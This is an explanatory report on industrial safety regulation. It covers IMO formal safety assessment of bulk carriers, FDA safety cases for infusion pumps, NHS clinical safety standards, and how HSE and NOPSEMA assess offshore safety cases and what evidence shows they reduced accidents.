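In 1992 a House of Lords committee proposed that every commercial ship should have a safety case. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes shipping rules, chose formal safety assessment instead. Under this method, governments and industry bodies analyse a whole class of ships and use the results to decide what the rules should be. Shipowners do not have to argue that their own ships are safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stayed closer to the British model in 2010, when it asked manufacturers of infusion pumps to argue that each new pump was safe.

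### The Lords' proposal

Lord Carver's committee examined ship safety after the 1987 capsize of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and the sinking of several large bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain and iron ore. Carver called the existing system "fundamentally unscientific" in a debate (Hansard, 1992). Its rules reflected past accidents, encouraged designers to do no more than comply, and barely covered how companies managed their ships. The classification societies, private bodies that certify hulls and machinery, depended on fees from the owners whose ships they inspected.

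The committee wanted governments to agree on safety goals for matters such as strength and stability. Each operator would then have to convince the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) that the ship met those goals under stated conditions. The conditions might limit corrosion or the speed of loading. They would also serve as a manual for successive captains and a checklist for port inspectors, which was a good way to keep the safety case in use on a ship that often changed crews.

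Carver presented this as a long-term aim. The data for setting the goals were poor, few operators could write an adequate safety case, and even fewer flag states could judge one. The shipping minister, the Earl of Caithness, saw the idea's "intellectual appeal" but doubted that many shipping companies had the expertise or interest.

The weakness of the flag states was the most serious obstacle. An oil company cannot move a North Sea field to a country with a more lenient regulator, but a shipowner can register a ship under another flag, and Carver said many were already doing so.

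### Assessing a class of ships

Britain took formal safety assessment to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 1993, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a paper by the International Association of Classification Societies. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* describes the method as partly a response to Piper Alpha. IMO issued interim guidelines in 1997 and full guidelines in 2002. Its safety and environment committees approved the latest revision in December 2024 and April 2025.

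The method has five steps. Japan's *Report on FSA Study on Bulk Carrier Safety* (2002) shows what they involve.

| Step | What Japan did |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify hazards | Asked 14 experts to score each hazard for frequency and severity |
| 2. Assess the risks | Used accident records and event trees to estimate how often ships would sink and people would die |
| 3. Find ways to control them | Considered double sides, thicker frames, repainting and stronger hatch covers, among others |
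| 4. Compare costs and benefits | Calculated the cost of each measure per death averted |
| 5. Make recommendations | Advised IMO to look further into thicker frames and corrosion control |

In the first step, analysts rank the hazards by adding each one's scores for frequency and harm. Such scales are usually logarithmic, so adding the scores amounts to multiplying frequency by harm. Japan's ranking led to a few main scenarios, such as the sea breaking through a ship's side or a hatch cover and flooding one hold after another.

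This approach avoids the problem of weak flag states, because IMO's members can examine one analysis together and turn it into a rule for everyone. But nobody has to show that a particular ship, given its condition and crew, is safe. Japan's study covered a typical bulk carrier in each of four sizes and left out human error, which Carver had blamed for about 80 per cent of shipping accidents. IMO deals with management separately, through a code that requires shipping companies to have a certified safety management system.

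### The cost of averting a death

The fourth step uses two measures. The first is the gross cost of averting a fatality:

gross cost = cost of the measure ÷ deaths averted.

The second subtracts any money the measure saves, for example because fewer ships sink:

net cost = (cost of the measure − money saved) ÷ deaths averted.

Most bulk carriers had a single layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. Japan estimated that adding double sides to a new ship of the largest type would cost $1.366 million. More than a third of this was income the owner would lose because the inner wall would take up cargo space.

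To estimate the benefit, experts went through past losses and judged whether double sides would have helped. They counted a probable success as one and a possible success as a half, and concluded that double sides would remove 73.3 per cent of the risk. The death rate on these ships was 0.0175 per ship per year, and Japan assumed that a ship lasts 25 years. Double sides would therefore avert

0.0175 × 0.733 × 25 = 0.321 deaths per ship.

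The gross cost is $1.366 million ÷ 0.321, or about $4.25 million per death averted. Double sides would also prevent losses averaging $295,000 per ship, which lowers the net cost to about $3.3 million per death averted.

These figures leave out rules IMO's members had agreed in 1997, which required new bulk carriers to stay afloat with one hold flooded. Japan estimated that those rules, together with stronger hatch covers, would remove 80 per cent of the risk on the largest ships. Double sides could then avert only a fifth as many deaths, about 0.064 per ship, and the gross cost per death averted would rise to about $21 million. This assumes that double sides would prevent the same share of the remaining deaths. If most of those deaths come from accidents that double sides would not prevent either, the cost is higher still.

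The same adjustment makes every measure look worse, as Japan's averages for all sizes of ship show.

| Measure | Gross cost per death averted | Gross cost once the 1997 rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker frames in the holds | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Repainting the frames every ten years | $2.0 million | $6.8 million |
| Double sides | $4.5 million | $15.9 million |

Norway had suggested a limit of about $3 million. Thicker frames pass easily and double sides fail, whether or not the 1997 rules are included, while repainting passes only if those rules are left out. Unlike the British test of gross disproportion, a limit of this kind does not favour safety when a measure costs slightly too much.

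The limit also goes out of date. IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) quotes a passage from the guidelines under which their figures are only illustrative and need updating every year, for instance by a rate of return of about 5 per cent. At that rate, $3 million in 2000 becomes about $10.7 million in 2026. Shipbuilding costs have also risen, so an analyst who used the old limit with today's prices would reject too many measures.

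The net cost per death averted can be negative, which means the measure pays for itself, but negative figures are misleading for ranking measures. Suppose two measures each save an owner a net $100,000. If one averts 0.1 deaths and the other 0.05, their net costs per death averted are −$1 million and −$2 million. The second looks better although it saves half as many lives. A review of the method, *Formal Safety Assessment* (2012), found deficiencies both in the method and in how people had applied it.

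### The dispute over double sides

Britain led a separate international study after its formal investigation into the Derbyshire, a bulk carrier that had sunk with 44 people on board. MarineLink's *Key risks to bulk carriers are identified as side shell failure* reports more than 500 ship casualties and over 2,000 deaths since 1978. The British-led study, like Japan's, found that failures of the ship's side and hatch covers were the main dangers.

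In December 2002 IMO's safety committee agreed to require double sides on all new bulk carriers at least 150 metres long, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual. Japan had told the committee that February that corrosion control was much more cost-effective. The recent sinking of the Prestige off Spain probably helped the proposal, even though the ship was an oil tanker rather than a bulk carrier. An industry executive said in The Motorship's *Double sides and raised bow in '07* that the sinking had "changed the mood in the committee".

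Greece, whose shipowners had large fleets of bulk carriers, then commissioned a team at Strathclyde University to re-examine the earlier studies, according to The Motorship's *Double side skin no longer mandated for bulk carriers*. The team concluded that compulsory double sides were not cost-effective. IMO's *Report of the MSC* records the debate that followed in May 2004.

Greece said the British-led study had overestimated how much double sides would reduce the risk and how long the ships would last. A stiffer hull could develop fatigue cracks, and the narrow space between the walls would be hard to inspect and paint, so it might rust more. Britain replied that the Greek study exaggerated the extra cost, used unrepresentative wave conditions and overestimated the risk reduction from the 1997 rules.

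By Japan's estimates, counting the 1997 rules more than tripled the cost of double sides per death averted. If those estimates were roughly right, Greece had the stronger argument on cost. But they depended on experts' opinions of old accidents, and Japan itself called its estimates of risk reduction coarse.

The Bahamas wanted to postpone the decision until someone had examined the Greek findings properly, but the committee went ahead and voted. Thirty-two delegations wanted double sides to be optional, 22 wanted them to be compulsory and 15 abstained. Britain reserved its position on the amended rules because it thought the vote had removed an important part of a linked package. The committee also approved draft strength standards for single-sided ships at the same meeting.

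Formal safety assessment did not settle the dispute, but it let each side identify the assumptions it rejected, which is harder when governments argue only about whether a rule seems sensible. IMO has since had expert groups review the studies it receives. IACS lists 25 studies or sets of studies, including seven on bulk carriers. It cites later analyses showing that the measures recommended in the bulk carrier studies had reduced the risk. Governments also tightened surveys and port inspections from the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

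Anyone can in principle read these studies, unlike an offshore safety case, but they are scattered among the papers of different meetings, and some exist only on outside websites whose links may expire. In February 2026 IACS asked IMO to collect them in one place.

### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug, food or fluid into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or the patient sets. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. A report does not prove the pump was at fault, but the FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design. In one fault, called key bounce, the software registered a single key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour might set the pump to 100.

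Most new infusion pumps reach the American market through applications in which the manufacturer shows that the pump is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. This saves work when the older product is good, but it can carry an old weakness into a new design. In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking manufacturers to include a safety assurance case, its name for a safety case, in these applications. It issued the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may try to satisfy the reviewers in another way.

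The manufacturer has to argue that the pump deals adequately with the hazards of its intended use, in the place where people will use it. The guidance covers hazards from software, hardware and electricity, as well as from users' mistakes. In an invented example, a hospital pump delivers morphine at a concentration of 1 milligram per millilitre. The part of the argument about giving too much might look like this:

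| Cause | Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Key bounce | The software ignores a second press that comes too soon | Tests on new and worn keypads |
| The nurse enters the wrong rate | The pump asks for confirmation of an unusually high rate | Trials with nurses on a simulated ward |
| The motor runs at full speed | A separate sensor cuts the power within 2 seconds | Tests with deliberately introduced faults |
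| Gravity empties the bag when someone removes the tube | A clamp closes automatically | Tests with the bag at its greatest height |

If the motor's full speed is 1,200 millilitres an hour, the patient receives at most 1,200 × 2 ÷ 3,600 = 0.67 millilitres in the 2 seconds before the power goes off, or 0.67 milligrams of morphine. Most adults would tolerate that, but it is several times a normal dose for a premature baby. The manufacturer would have to exclude premature babies from the intended use, require a weaker solution or make the sensor faster. This problem could easily go unnoticed in a list of passed tests, because the sensor works as specified.

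Cutting the power to a drug pump can also be dangerous. A patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug may die if the pump stops, so the manufacturer needs a separate argument about giving too little of it.

Manufacturers already kept risk management files, which list hazards and the measures against them, so the safety case partly duplicated existing work. It also explained why the measures were enough. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body, published a guide to writing safety cases in 2014 and revised it in 2019. The FDA normally publishes only a summary of each successful application, and there is little published evidence on how good the cases were or whether they led manufacturers to change their designs.

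The FDA did not extend the request to medical devices in general, though other manufacturers can use the method voluntarily. The request also did little about pumps already in hospitals, since a manufacturer makes the argument only when it applies to sell a new or significantly changed model.

### Safety cases in the NHS

The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires safety cases for health software under two standards, whose 2018 editions are called DCB0129 and DCB0160. The first applies to the manufacturer and the second to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

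The division makes sense because many hazards depend on how a hospital sets up the software. The manufacturer of a prescribing system can show that it displays doses correctly, but only the hospital knows whether its staff have entered the right list of drugs and what they will do if the system fails. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer must make the whole argument, although it can only study how nurses use a pump and cannot control a hospital's training or staffing. However, the FDA's reviewers examine the manufacturer's case before the pump goes on sale, while the English standards do not require a regulator to accept either report.

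Some NHS hospitals have also tried writing safety cases for patient care itself, such as the steps for getting a patient the right medicines. Liberati and colleagues studied this experiment in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2024), using 143 interviews and 13 of the safety cases. Staff found hazards that they had missed before, but the work took skills and time that the hospitals could hardly spare. Some hazards were beyond the control of the staff who found them, and a few seemed beyond the control of the hospital's board. Senior managers also had to choose between fixing a danger that a safety case had predicted and fixing one that had already harmed patients.

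## How do regulators assess and accept a safety case?

An offshore operator cannot start production until HSE has accepted its safety case, whereas an English hospital can start using new software without a regulator accepting the software's safety case. Offshore, acceptance means that specialists have read the document and think the company has made a reasoned case. In instructions under the 2005 offshore regulations, HSE told inspectors that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors check most of the case against the platform later.

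### From submission to decision

The operator submits its case through an online portal to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the energy department's environmental regulator. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) allows 180 days for a production platform and 90 for other installations, such as drilling rigs.

| Days, for a production platform | What happens |
|---|---|
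| 1–15 | A manager reviews the whole case briefly and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance |
| From 16 | Specialists read the parts assigned to them and raise issues |
| Up to 104 | The company answers |
| 85–120 | The manager checks progress and considers whether to extend the deadline |
| Up to 170 | Specialists assess the answers and finish their reports |
| 171–180 | The manager makes a recommendation, and someone else decides |

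The specialists may examine only the topics the manager assigns them. They do not have to reassess information that HSE has already accepted.

Suppose the operator of a new gas platform claims that its two fire pumps will both fail only 4 times in 10,000 emergencies, because each fails independently one time in 50 (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). The fire specialist notices that one pump will be out of service for four weeks a year, or 7.7 per cent of the time. During those weeks the platform depends on the other pump, so the average chance of having no pump is

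(0.923 × 0.0004) + (0.077 × 0.02) = 0.0019,

nearly five times the company's figure. The specialist raises this in a formal note, and the company might answer by promising to hire a spare pump during maintenance. After the decision, the company has to put such answers into the safety case itself. Otherwise an engineer reading it ten years later would not know why the platform needs the spare.

Under the 2005 instructions, the company must show that its arrangements are adequate, but does not have to prove it. The case fails if the management system is unlikely to secure compliance with the law, if the risk assessment is too poor to base decisions on, or if further precautions are reasonably practicable. HSE can accept a case for an installation that does not yet comply with the law if the case includes a plan to make it comply.

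Specialists sometimes disagree, and the hardest situation is when only one finds the case unacceptable. A majority vote would be a poor way to settle this, because an excellent structure does not make up for inadequate fire protection. Under the procedure in HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2023), participants write down their views and then meet. If they cannot agree, the case manager tries to resolve the disagreement. If that fails, an operations manager from outside the case appoints a panel, which must include an independent specialist in the subject. The operations manager then makes the decision. The whole procedure should take about 16 days.

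### Checking the platform

HSE accepts a case based on the document and the company's answers, without verifying them on site. It therefore treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious breach. But an honest mistake can also go undetected. An assessor in an office could not have seen that the Nimrod's safety case described fire protection the aircraft did not have.

The assessment gives inspectors a list of things to check. In its 1995 evaluation, HSE described drawing up an inspection plan for each installation from the assessment of its safety case. The plans commonly covered whether the company had made the improvements it promised, whether its internal audits worked, and how well it had trained the installation's manager for emergencies. On the invented gas platform, an inspector would ask to see the hired pump.

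Regulators' work after acceptance matters because equipment deteriorates. Australian operators reported 209 failures of safety-critical control measures in 2025, according to *Quarterly Tables 2025* from NOPSEMA, the country's offshore regulator. NOPSEMA made 83 safety inspections that year. The regulations Australia remade in 2024 clarify that an operator may have to revise its safety case if a critical control measure is lost or removed (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

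### What each permission binds the company to do

In 2000 HSE published a discussion document on how it regulated the offshore, railway, chemical and nuclear industries. Its deputy director general, David Eves, told Personnel Today that HSE was not proposing the same legal framework for all of them. Respondents wanted clearer reasons for requiring permission in some industries, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the Health and Safety Commission drafted a policy in response. Brightmine's *HSC finalises permissioning principles for major risks* records that the Commission adopted the policy after a further consultation.

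The legal form of the regulator's decision still differs between regimes. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* (2025) lists consents, licences and the acceptance of safety cases as forms of permission, but not HSE's conclusions on a chemical site's safety report.

| Form | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| Nuclear consent | The licensee may not go past a specified point until it has the consent |
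| Nuclear approval | The licensee must follow the approved arrangements and may not change them without further approval |
| Nuclear agreement | The licensee may carry out a particular proposal |
| Nuclear direction | The licensee must do, or stop doing, what the regulator orders |
| Offshore acceptance | The operator may run the installation, and must follow the procedures in the accepted case |
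| Conclusions on a chemical safety report | The operator of a new site must wait for them before building or starting up, but does not need a favourable verdict |

These nuclear permissions let the regulator control individual steps on a site that already has a licence. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) made the start-up of a new cooling system a hold-point, the licensee could install the system but not start it. According to ONR, only a formal consent releases a hold-point of this kind. An approval has a more lasting effect because the licensee cannot change an approved procedure without going back to ONR. This protects a good procedure from careless changes, but it also applies to improvements.

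ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) distinguishes primary powers, which come directly from the licence conditions, from derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements for meeting them. For example, if a licensee writes a procedure that requires ONR's agreement for the most important modifications, it has to follow that procedure.

Offshore acceptance covers the whole installation at once, so HSE has less control over individual steps. Under the 2005 regulations, an operator had to submit a revised case before a major modification. It could start the work before HSE accepted the revision, but could not operate the modified platform until HSE had done so. By then the operator might have spent millions of pounds, which would make a refusal much harder on both sides.

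### The first offshore round

HSE had to assess 216 cases for existing installations between November 1993 and November 1995. It agreed with the industry to start with 61 "exemplars", including at least one from each operator. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) explains that companies could then use the comments on one case to improve their others.

HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by the end of March 1995. By then it had finished 92 and accepted 89 of them. Two of the other three did not legally need acceptance, and HSE had not refused any cases.

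HSE had also sent companies 588 formal notes about issues serious enough to affect acceptance. Thirteen concerned problems that the company had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and the other 575 concerned problems that might prevent acceptance. Companies had resolved 545 of the 588. HSE analysed the notes for a limited number of cases.

| Subject of the note | Share | Result | Share |
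|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 45% | Clearer safety argument | 45% |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | 40% | Further information only | 45% |
| Management | 15% | Tangible safety improvement | 10% |

If the sample was typical, the 588 notes led to about 59 tangible improvements. For example, the owner of one floating production platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE asked about a catastrophic mooring failure, and the operator of another platform brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year. The changes HSE gave as examples cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

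Nine in ten notes still led only to written responses. Some were useful, since a clearer argument helps the people who run the platform, but a company could easily see the exercise as just correspondence. HSE replied that companies made many improvements before submitting their cases because they knew someone would examine them. This is plausible and may be the main benefit of assessment, but HSE admitted that it could not easily measure the effect.

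The small share of notes about management is more worrying, given that Occidental neglected the permit system on Piper Alpha. An engineer can find a calculation error from the documents alone, but may not be able to tell a bad management system from a good one by its written description.

In one case, a semi-submersible drilling rig left British waters because of HSE's questions. Its owner had failed to show that the risks to people were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. This had the same effect as a refusal, though HSE does not count it as one in its figures.

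HSE was less successful with new designs. By March 1995 it had received 13 design safety cases, some too late for its comments to have much effect. Companies had an incentive to wait because a detailed case needs a detailed design, which is expensive to change. Britain later replaced these cases with a shorter notification, and Australia's 2024 regulations introduced a similar scheme.

### Refusals in Australia

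NOPSEMA refuses safety cases fairly often. In 2025 it completed assessments of 14 new cases and 99 revisions of existing ones. It accepted 12 of the new cases (86 per cent) and 81 of the revisions (82 per cent), so it turned down 20 of 113, or about 18 per cent. The total of 93 acceptances matches NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*, but its *Annual Tables 2025* count only 94 revisions, which would make it 15 refusals out of 108, or 14 per cent. In the first quarter of 2026 NOPSEMA accepted 14 of 16, according to its *Quarterly Data Tables* (2026).

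These figures do not show that NOPSEMA is stricter than HSE was in 1995. HSE gave every company a chance to resolve issues before rejecting its case, and had up to two years to negotiate. Refusing a case then could have shut down a working platform. Most Australian decisions concern revisions, and an operator whose revision is rejected can normally continue under its old case. NOPSEMA's figures also leave out cases that companies withdraw, so the British rig would not have appeared in them either.

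Withdrawing an acceptance is much rarer. Between 2016 and 2025, NOPSEMA completed 884 assessments, issued 11 requests for a revised case, and gave notice three times that it intended to withdraw an acceptance.

### What a regulator needs

To refuse a safety case, a regulator needs specialists who can explain what is wrong with it, and oil companies also want to hire them. During the first round of offshore safety cases, HSE's offshore division put assessing them ahead of all other work, which left its specialists less time to inspect platforms.

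Companies now pay much of the cost of assessing safety cases. British operators pay HSE fees for assessing their cases and for advising them on preparing one. Australia charges levies, which NOPSEMA's *Cost Effectiveness Report 2024-2025* divides among safety cases, wells and environment plans. Fees can make a regulator look dependent on the industry, but an offshore operator cannot choose a more lenient regulator, as a shipowner can. Railtrack had a more serious conflict of interest than either offshore regulator because it judged the safety cases of its own customers.

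Assessors have to sample when a case runs to hundreds of pages. The rule against reassessing accepted information saves time, but an error that the first assessor missed may survive every later revision. Such errors are most likely to survive where two subjects overlap, such as maintenance and fire protection, because each specialist may assume that the other has checked.

Some of the assessment work has also moved to the companies. HSE strongly encourages operators to fill in the templates its specialists use, and has found that this speeds up assessment and improves the submissions. The completed templates presumably help specialists find evidence quickly, but they also let the company choose which evidence the specialist sees first, and they will not include weaknesses the company has overlooked. Hiring an outside reviewer does not solve this problem unless someone checks the reviewer's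 work. For example, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case approved reports it had not read.

Deadlines protect companies from delay but put pressure on assessors. If a company answers late or badly, HSE can extend its timetable only with the company's agreement. HSE could still refuse the case on the evidence it has, but an HSE manager who has spent five months negotiating improvements may find that hard, particularly if only one specialist is unhappy.

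Assessment can also blur responsibility. The company remains legally responsible after acceptance, but its managers may reasonably feel reassured because government specialists have read the case and raised no further objections. The more HSE helps improve a case, the stronger that feeling is likely to be, and the harder it becomes for HSE to criticise the result. Norway avoids approving risk analyses for this reason.

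### Challenging a refusal

In the first round of offshore safety cases, a company could ask the members of HSE's governing body to review a refusal by the offshore division. No case had reached that stage by March 1995. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a company can appeal if the regulator does not accept its safety case, makes certain findings of fact, or decides that the company is no longer capable of meeting its legal duties.

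A chemical site's operator has no acceptance decision to challenge, but it can appeal to an employment tribunal against an improvement or prohibition notice under the 1974 Act. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force until the tribunal decides. A nuclear licensee that failed to get a consent would normally have to seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether ONR acted lawfully and does not decide for itself whether the plant is safe.

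If HSE refuses to accept an offshore safety case, the company that prepared it can appeal. Workers have no equivalent right to challenge an acceptance, even though they have to live on the platform.

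## Did safety cases reduce accidents?

Safety cases probably helped make British offshore platforms safer in the 1990s, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the improvement they caused. There is less evidence for chemical sites. Britain's railways had some of their safest years after they stopped using safety cases.

### Why it is hard to tell

No accident on a British offshore installation since 1988 has come close to Piper Alpha, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. The North Sea's record up to 1988 suggests a rate of roughly one every 20 years. Even if that rate had not changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none in the 31 years since safety cases became compulsory (e^(−31/20) ≈ 0.21).

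A better test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases over the same years. Britain can't provide that comparison because it required every installation to have one. Comparing the same platforms before and after 1992 doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases, because the government also changed the regulator and ordered new shutdown valves. Some companies also improved their platforms early because they expected the new law. The workforce has since shrunk, from 33,664 full-time equivalents in 2014/15, according to Oil and Gas Advancement, to about 22,000 in 2021.

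Oil and gas leaks are far more common than disasters and can lead to them, so they are a more useful measure. But the regulator's database of leaks, which Cullen had recommended, was only about three years old when Bruce (1995) described it in *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database*. The leak figures therefore begin at about the same time as safety cases, with no earlier period for comparison.

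### HSE's interim evaluation

HSE evaluated the offshore regulations in 1995, two years after they took effect. Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed managers and workers and estimated the costs, while HSE studied the risk figures in the safety cases.

Managers at the 21 companies surveyed generally supported safety cases. Most thought changes in attitudes and procedures had mattered more than new equipment. But only nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to the Cullen report, which had recommended the regulations.

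The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, mostly at heliports. Of these, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were being managed. More than one in five thought HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases, so some of that confidence may have come from a misunderstanding.

Researchers estimated that the offshore industry spent or committed £2.3–2.6 billion on safety between 1988 and the end of 1995 as a result of Piper Alpha and the Cullen report. They attributed about £1.2–1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations, though companies found these costs hard to separate from the rest. HSE had predicted benefits of £2.6–4.6 billion by 2006, most of them from fewer ordinary accidents. By 1995 companies could quantify only small savings.

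### Four deaths a year, or one?

The evaluation's most striking result came from 13 installations whose safety cases gave risk figures before and after planned improvements. HSE calculated from these figures that expected deaths would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 per cent. This was a forecast rather than a count of actual deaths, and it relied on the operators' own calculations and assumed that the improvements would be finished and would work.

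HSE calculated the expected deaths for each installation by multiplying the individual risk by twice the number of people on board, to include workers on leave ashore. One platform had 155 people on board and a yearly risk of 3.9 in 1,000, which gives 310 × 0.0039 = 1.2 expected deaths a year. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the total reduction.

| Installation, by year it started up | People on board | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Expected deaths a year, before and after |
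|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete platform, 1970 | 183 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 0.62 in 1,000 | 0.92 → 0.23 |
| Steel platform, 1978 | 155 | 3.9 in 1,000 | 0.83 in 1,000 | 1.21 → 0.26 |
| Steel platform, 1978 | 214 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 0.52 in 1,000 | 0.94 → 0.22 |
| All 13 installations | 1,127 | | | 4 → 1.19 |

On all three platforms, a worker's estimated risk of death started above HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 per year and ended below it. If the figures were even roughly right, that was a valuable improvement. But the owners were already rebuilding these platforms, partly for commercial reasons, so they might have done some of the work anyway.

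The figures also look too high. The 13 installations employed about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so 4 deaths a year on them would imply about 50 across the industry, the equivalent of a Piper Alpha disaster every three or four years. HSE defined the risk for someone who was exposed all the time, so it may have doubled the totals by counting workers on leave. Halving that estimate would still give about 25 deaths a year across the industry, far above the normal record. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the operators overestimated the risk.

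HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is true of errors that affect both figures equally, but a company that exaggerated the original danger would also have exaggerated the benefit of removing it. HSE said that other influences had probably contributed to the reduction. A year later, an HSE official gave the 70 per cent figure in Oil & Gas Journal and credited it to the new regime without that caveat.

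HSE had planned a fuller evaluation for 1996, and the Aberdeen firm AUPEC completed a study for HSE in 1999, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime*. Costs have continued to be easier to measure than benefits in official reviews. For example, HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* regulations of 2015 estimated that extending independent verification cost about £45,000 per installation, but gave no figure for the benefits of the new rules.

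### Did leaks become rarer?

The most careful statistical study, *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, analysed British offshore leaks from 1995 to 2011. It allowed for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth. Leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period (0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.59). The worst leaks fell much faster, from an average of 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12.

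Acheampong and colleagues credit both the companies and the regulator for the downward trend. The trend is what one would expect if safety cases worked, but better technology could also have produced it. When the researchers added the oil price to their model, the trend was no longer statistically significant. The oil price rose for much of the period, so the model may have been unable to separate its effect from the trend.

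HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) gives more recent figures. The trade body Offshore Energies UK has also published unvalidated data in its *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | All recorded leaks | Leaks reportable under the main British rules | Major leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 105 | 105 | 8 |
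| 2016 | 100 | 61 | 2 |
| 2021 | 91 | 63 | 1 |
| 2023 | 85 | 62 | 0 |
| 2024 | 92 | 62 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 56 | 0 |

HSE calculates the leak rate by dividing the number of leaks by daily production. The rate was 67 leaks per million barrels a day in both 2012 and 2021, but the 2021 figure includes 28 leaks that companies had to report only because of European rules that applied from 2015. Without those leaks, the 2021 rate would have been about 46, nearly a third lower than in 2012.

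Most of that improvement came early. Reportable leaks have stayed between 52 and 67 a year since 2016, although production has declined. In 2022, HSE began a programme of inspections focused on company leadership after noting a "stagnating safety record", according to HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* (2025).

The count of major leaks has fallen further, but it depends partly on judgement. HSE (2025) told an industry committee that some large gas leaks in 2024 were rated lower because of their location or because they were unlikely to escalate. In May 2025 a leak of 6,890 kg of gas on the Golden Eagle platform counted as minor. According to OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026), the first major leak of 2026 was 500 kg of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

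### Few deaths, poor maintenance

HSE recorded four deaths offshore between 2012 and 2021. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 73,000, based on about 290,000 worker-years estimated from HSE's injury rates. The reported injury rate fell by about a third, from 469 to 317 per 100,000 workers.

These figures leave out helicopter flights and rigs in transit. Four people died in a helicopter crash off Shetland in 2013, for example. In May 2026 a court fined Ensco Offshore UK over a worker's death during a rig move. HSE (2026) said simple precautions would very probably have prevented the death.

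A low injury rate is also weak evidence that the risk of disaster is low. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The condition of valves and fire pumps is a better guide, and Britain's record on that is worse than its record on injuries.

Inspections under HSE's asset integrity programme of 2004 to 2007 found more than half of about 100 installations in poor condition. HSE reported in 2009 that companies had made progress, so the programme probably led to some improvement.

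Maintenance is still a weakness. In 2021 HSE inspectors rated 26 per cent of the subjects they examined as poor or worse, and maintenance was the most common problem. The figure was 30 per cent in 2024, according to the training company Astutis. Inspectors visit riskier installations and weaker operators more often, so these figures probably make the average platform look worse than it is.

### Norway and the Gulf of Mexico

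Norway requires risk analyses but does not formally accept them, so comparing it with Britain is a rough test of whether acceptance matters. The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, recorded no fatal accidents offshore in 2025. It recorded five hydrocarbon leaks, against 67 in Britain, but the two counts are not directly comparable because Norway's covers only leaks of at least 0.1 kg a second, while the British list includes one of 0.04 kg in total.

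The trends are easier to compare. Incidents that could have become major accidents have been level in Norway since 2013, much as British leaks have been since 2016. Norway also has maintenance problems. Its backlog of preventive maintenance on permanent installations nearly doubled in 2025, and more than 40 per cent of workers surveyed thought inadequate maintenance had made them less safe. Formal acceptance may therefore matter less than what the two countries share, such as a broad legal duty on the operator and a specialist regulator.

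The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to be killed per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is good evidence that the American system was worse in some way. It is weaker evidence for safety cases, because the European figures include Norway and the regions differ in their weather, wells and mix of work.

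### Chemical sites and railways

The number of major accidents reported under the Seveso directives has risen. The European Commission's 1994 study covered 130 accidents since 1982, or about 11 a year, and since 2000 the figure has been closer to 30 a year. But countries under-reported in the early years, the European Union has since admitted many new members, and the number of sites covered has grown to about 12,000. The rise therefore does not show that chemical plants became more dangerous, and the raw count cannot show whether safety reports worked.

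Records for British trains go back much further. Andrew Evans, a transport risk specialist at Imperial College London, found that fatal train accidents per mile had been falling since the 1960s, and that the privatised railway did at least as well as the earlier trend predicted. Safety cases may have helped to keep the trend going while the industry was broken up. But no passenger died in a train accident between February 2007 and August 2020, after certificates had replaced safety cases. This was partly due to the train protection system that ministers had made compulsory in 1999 through a prescriptive rule.

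### Research on the method

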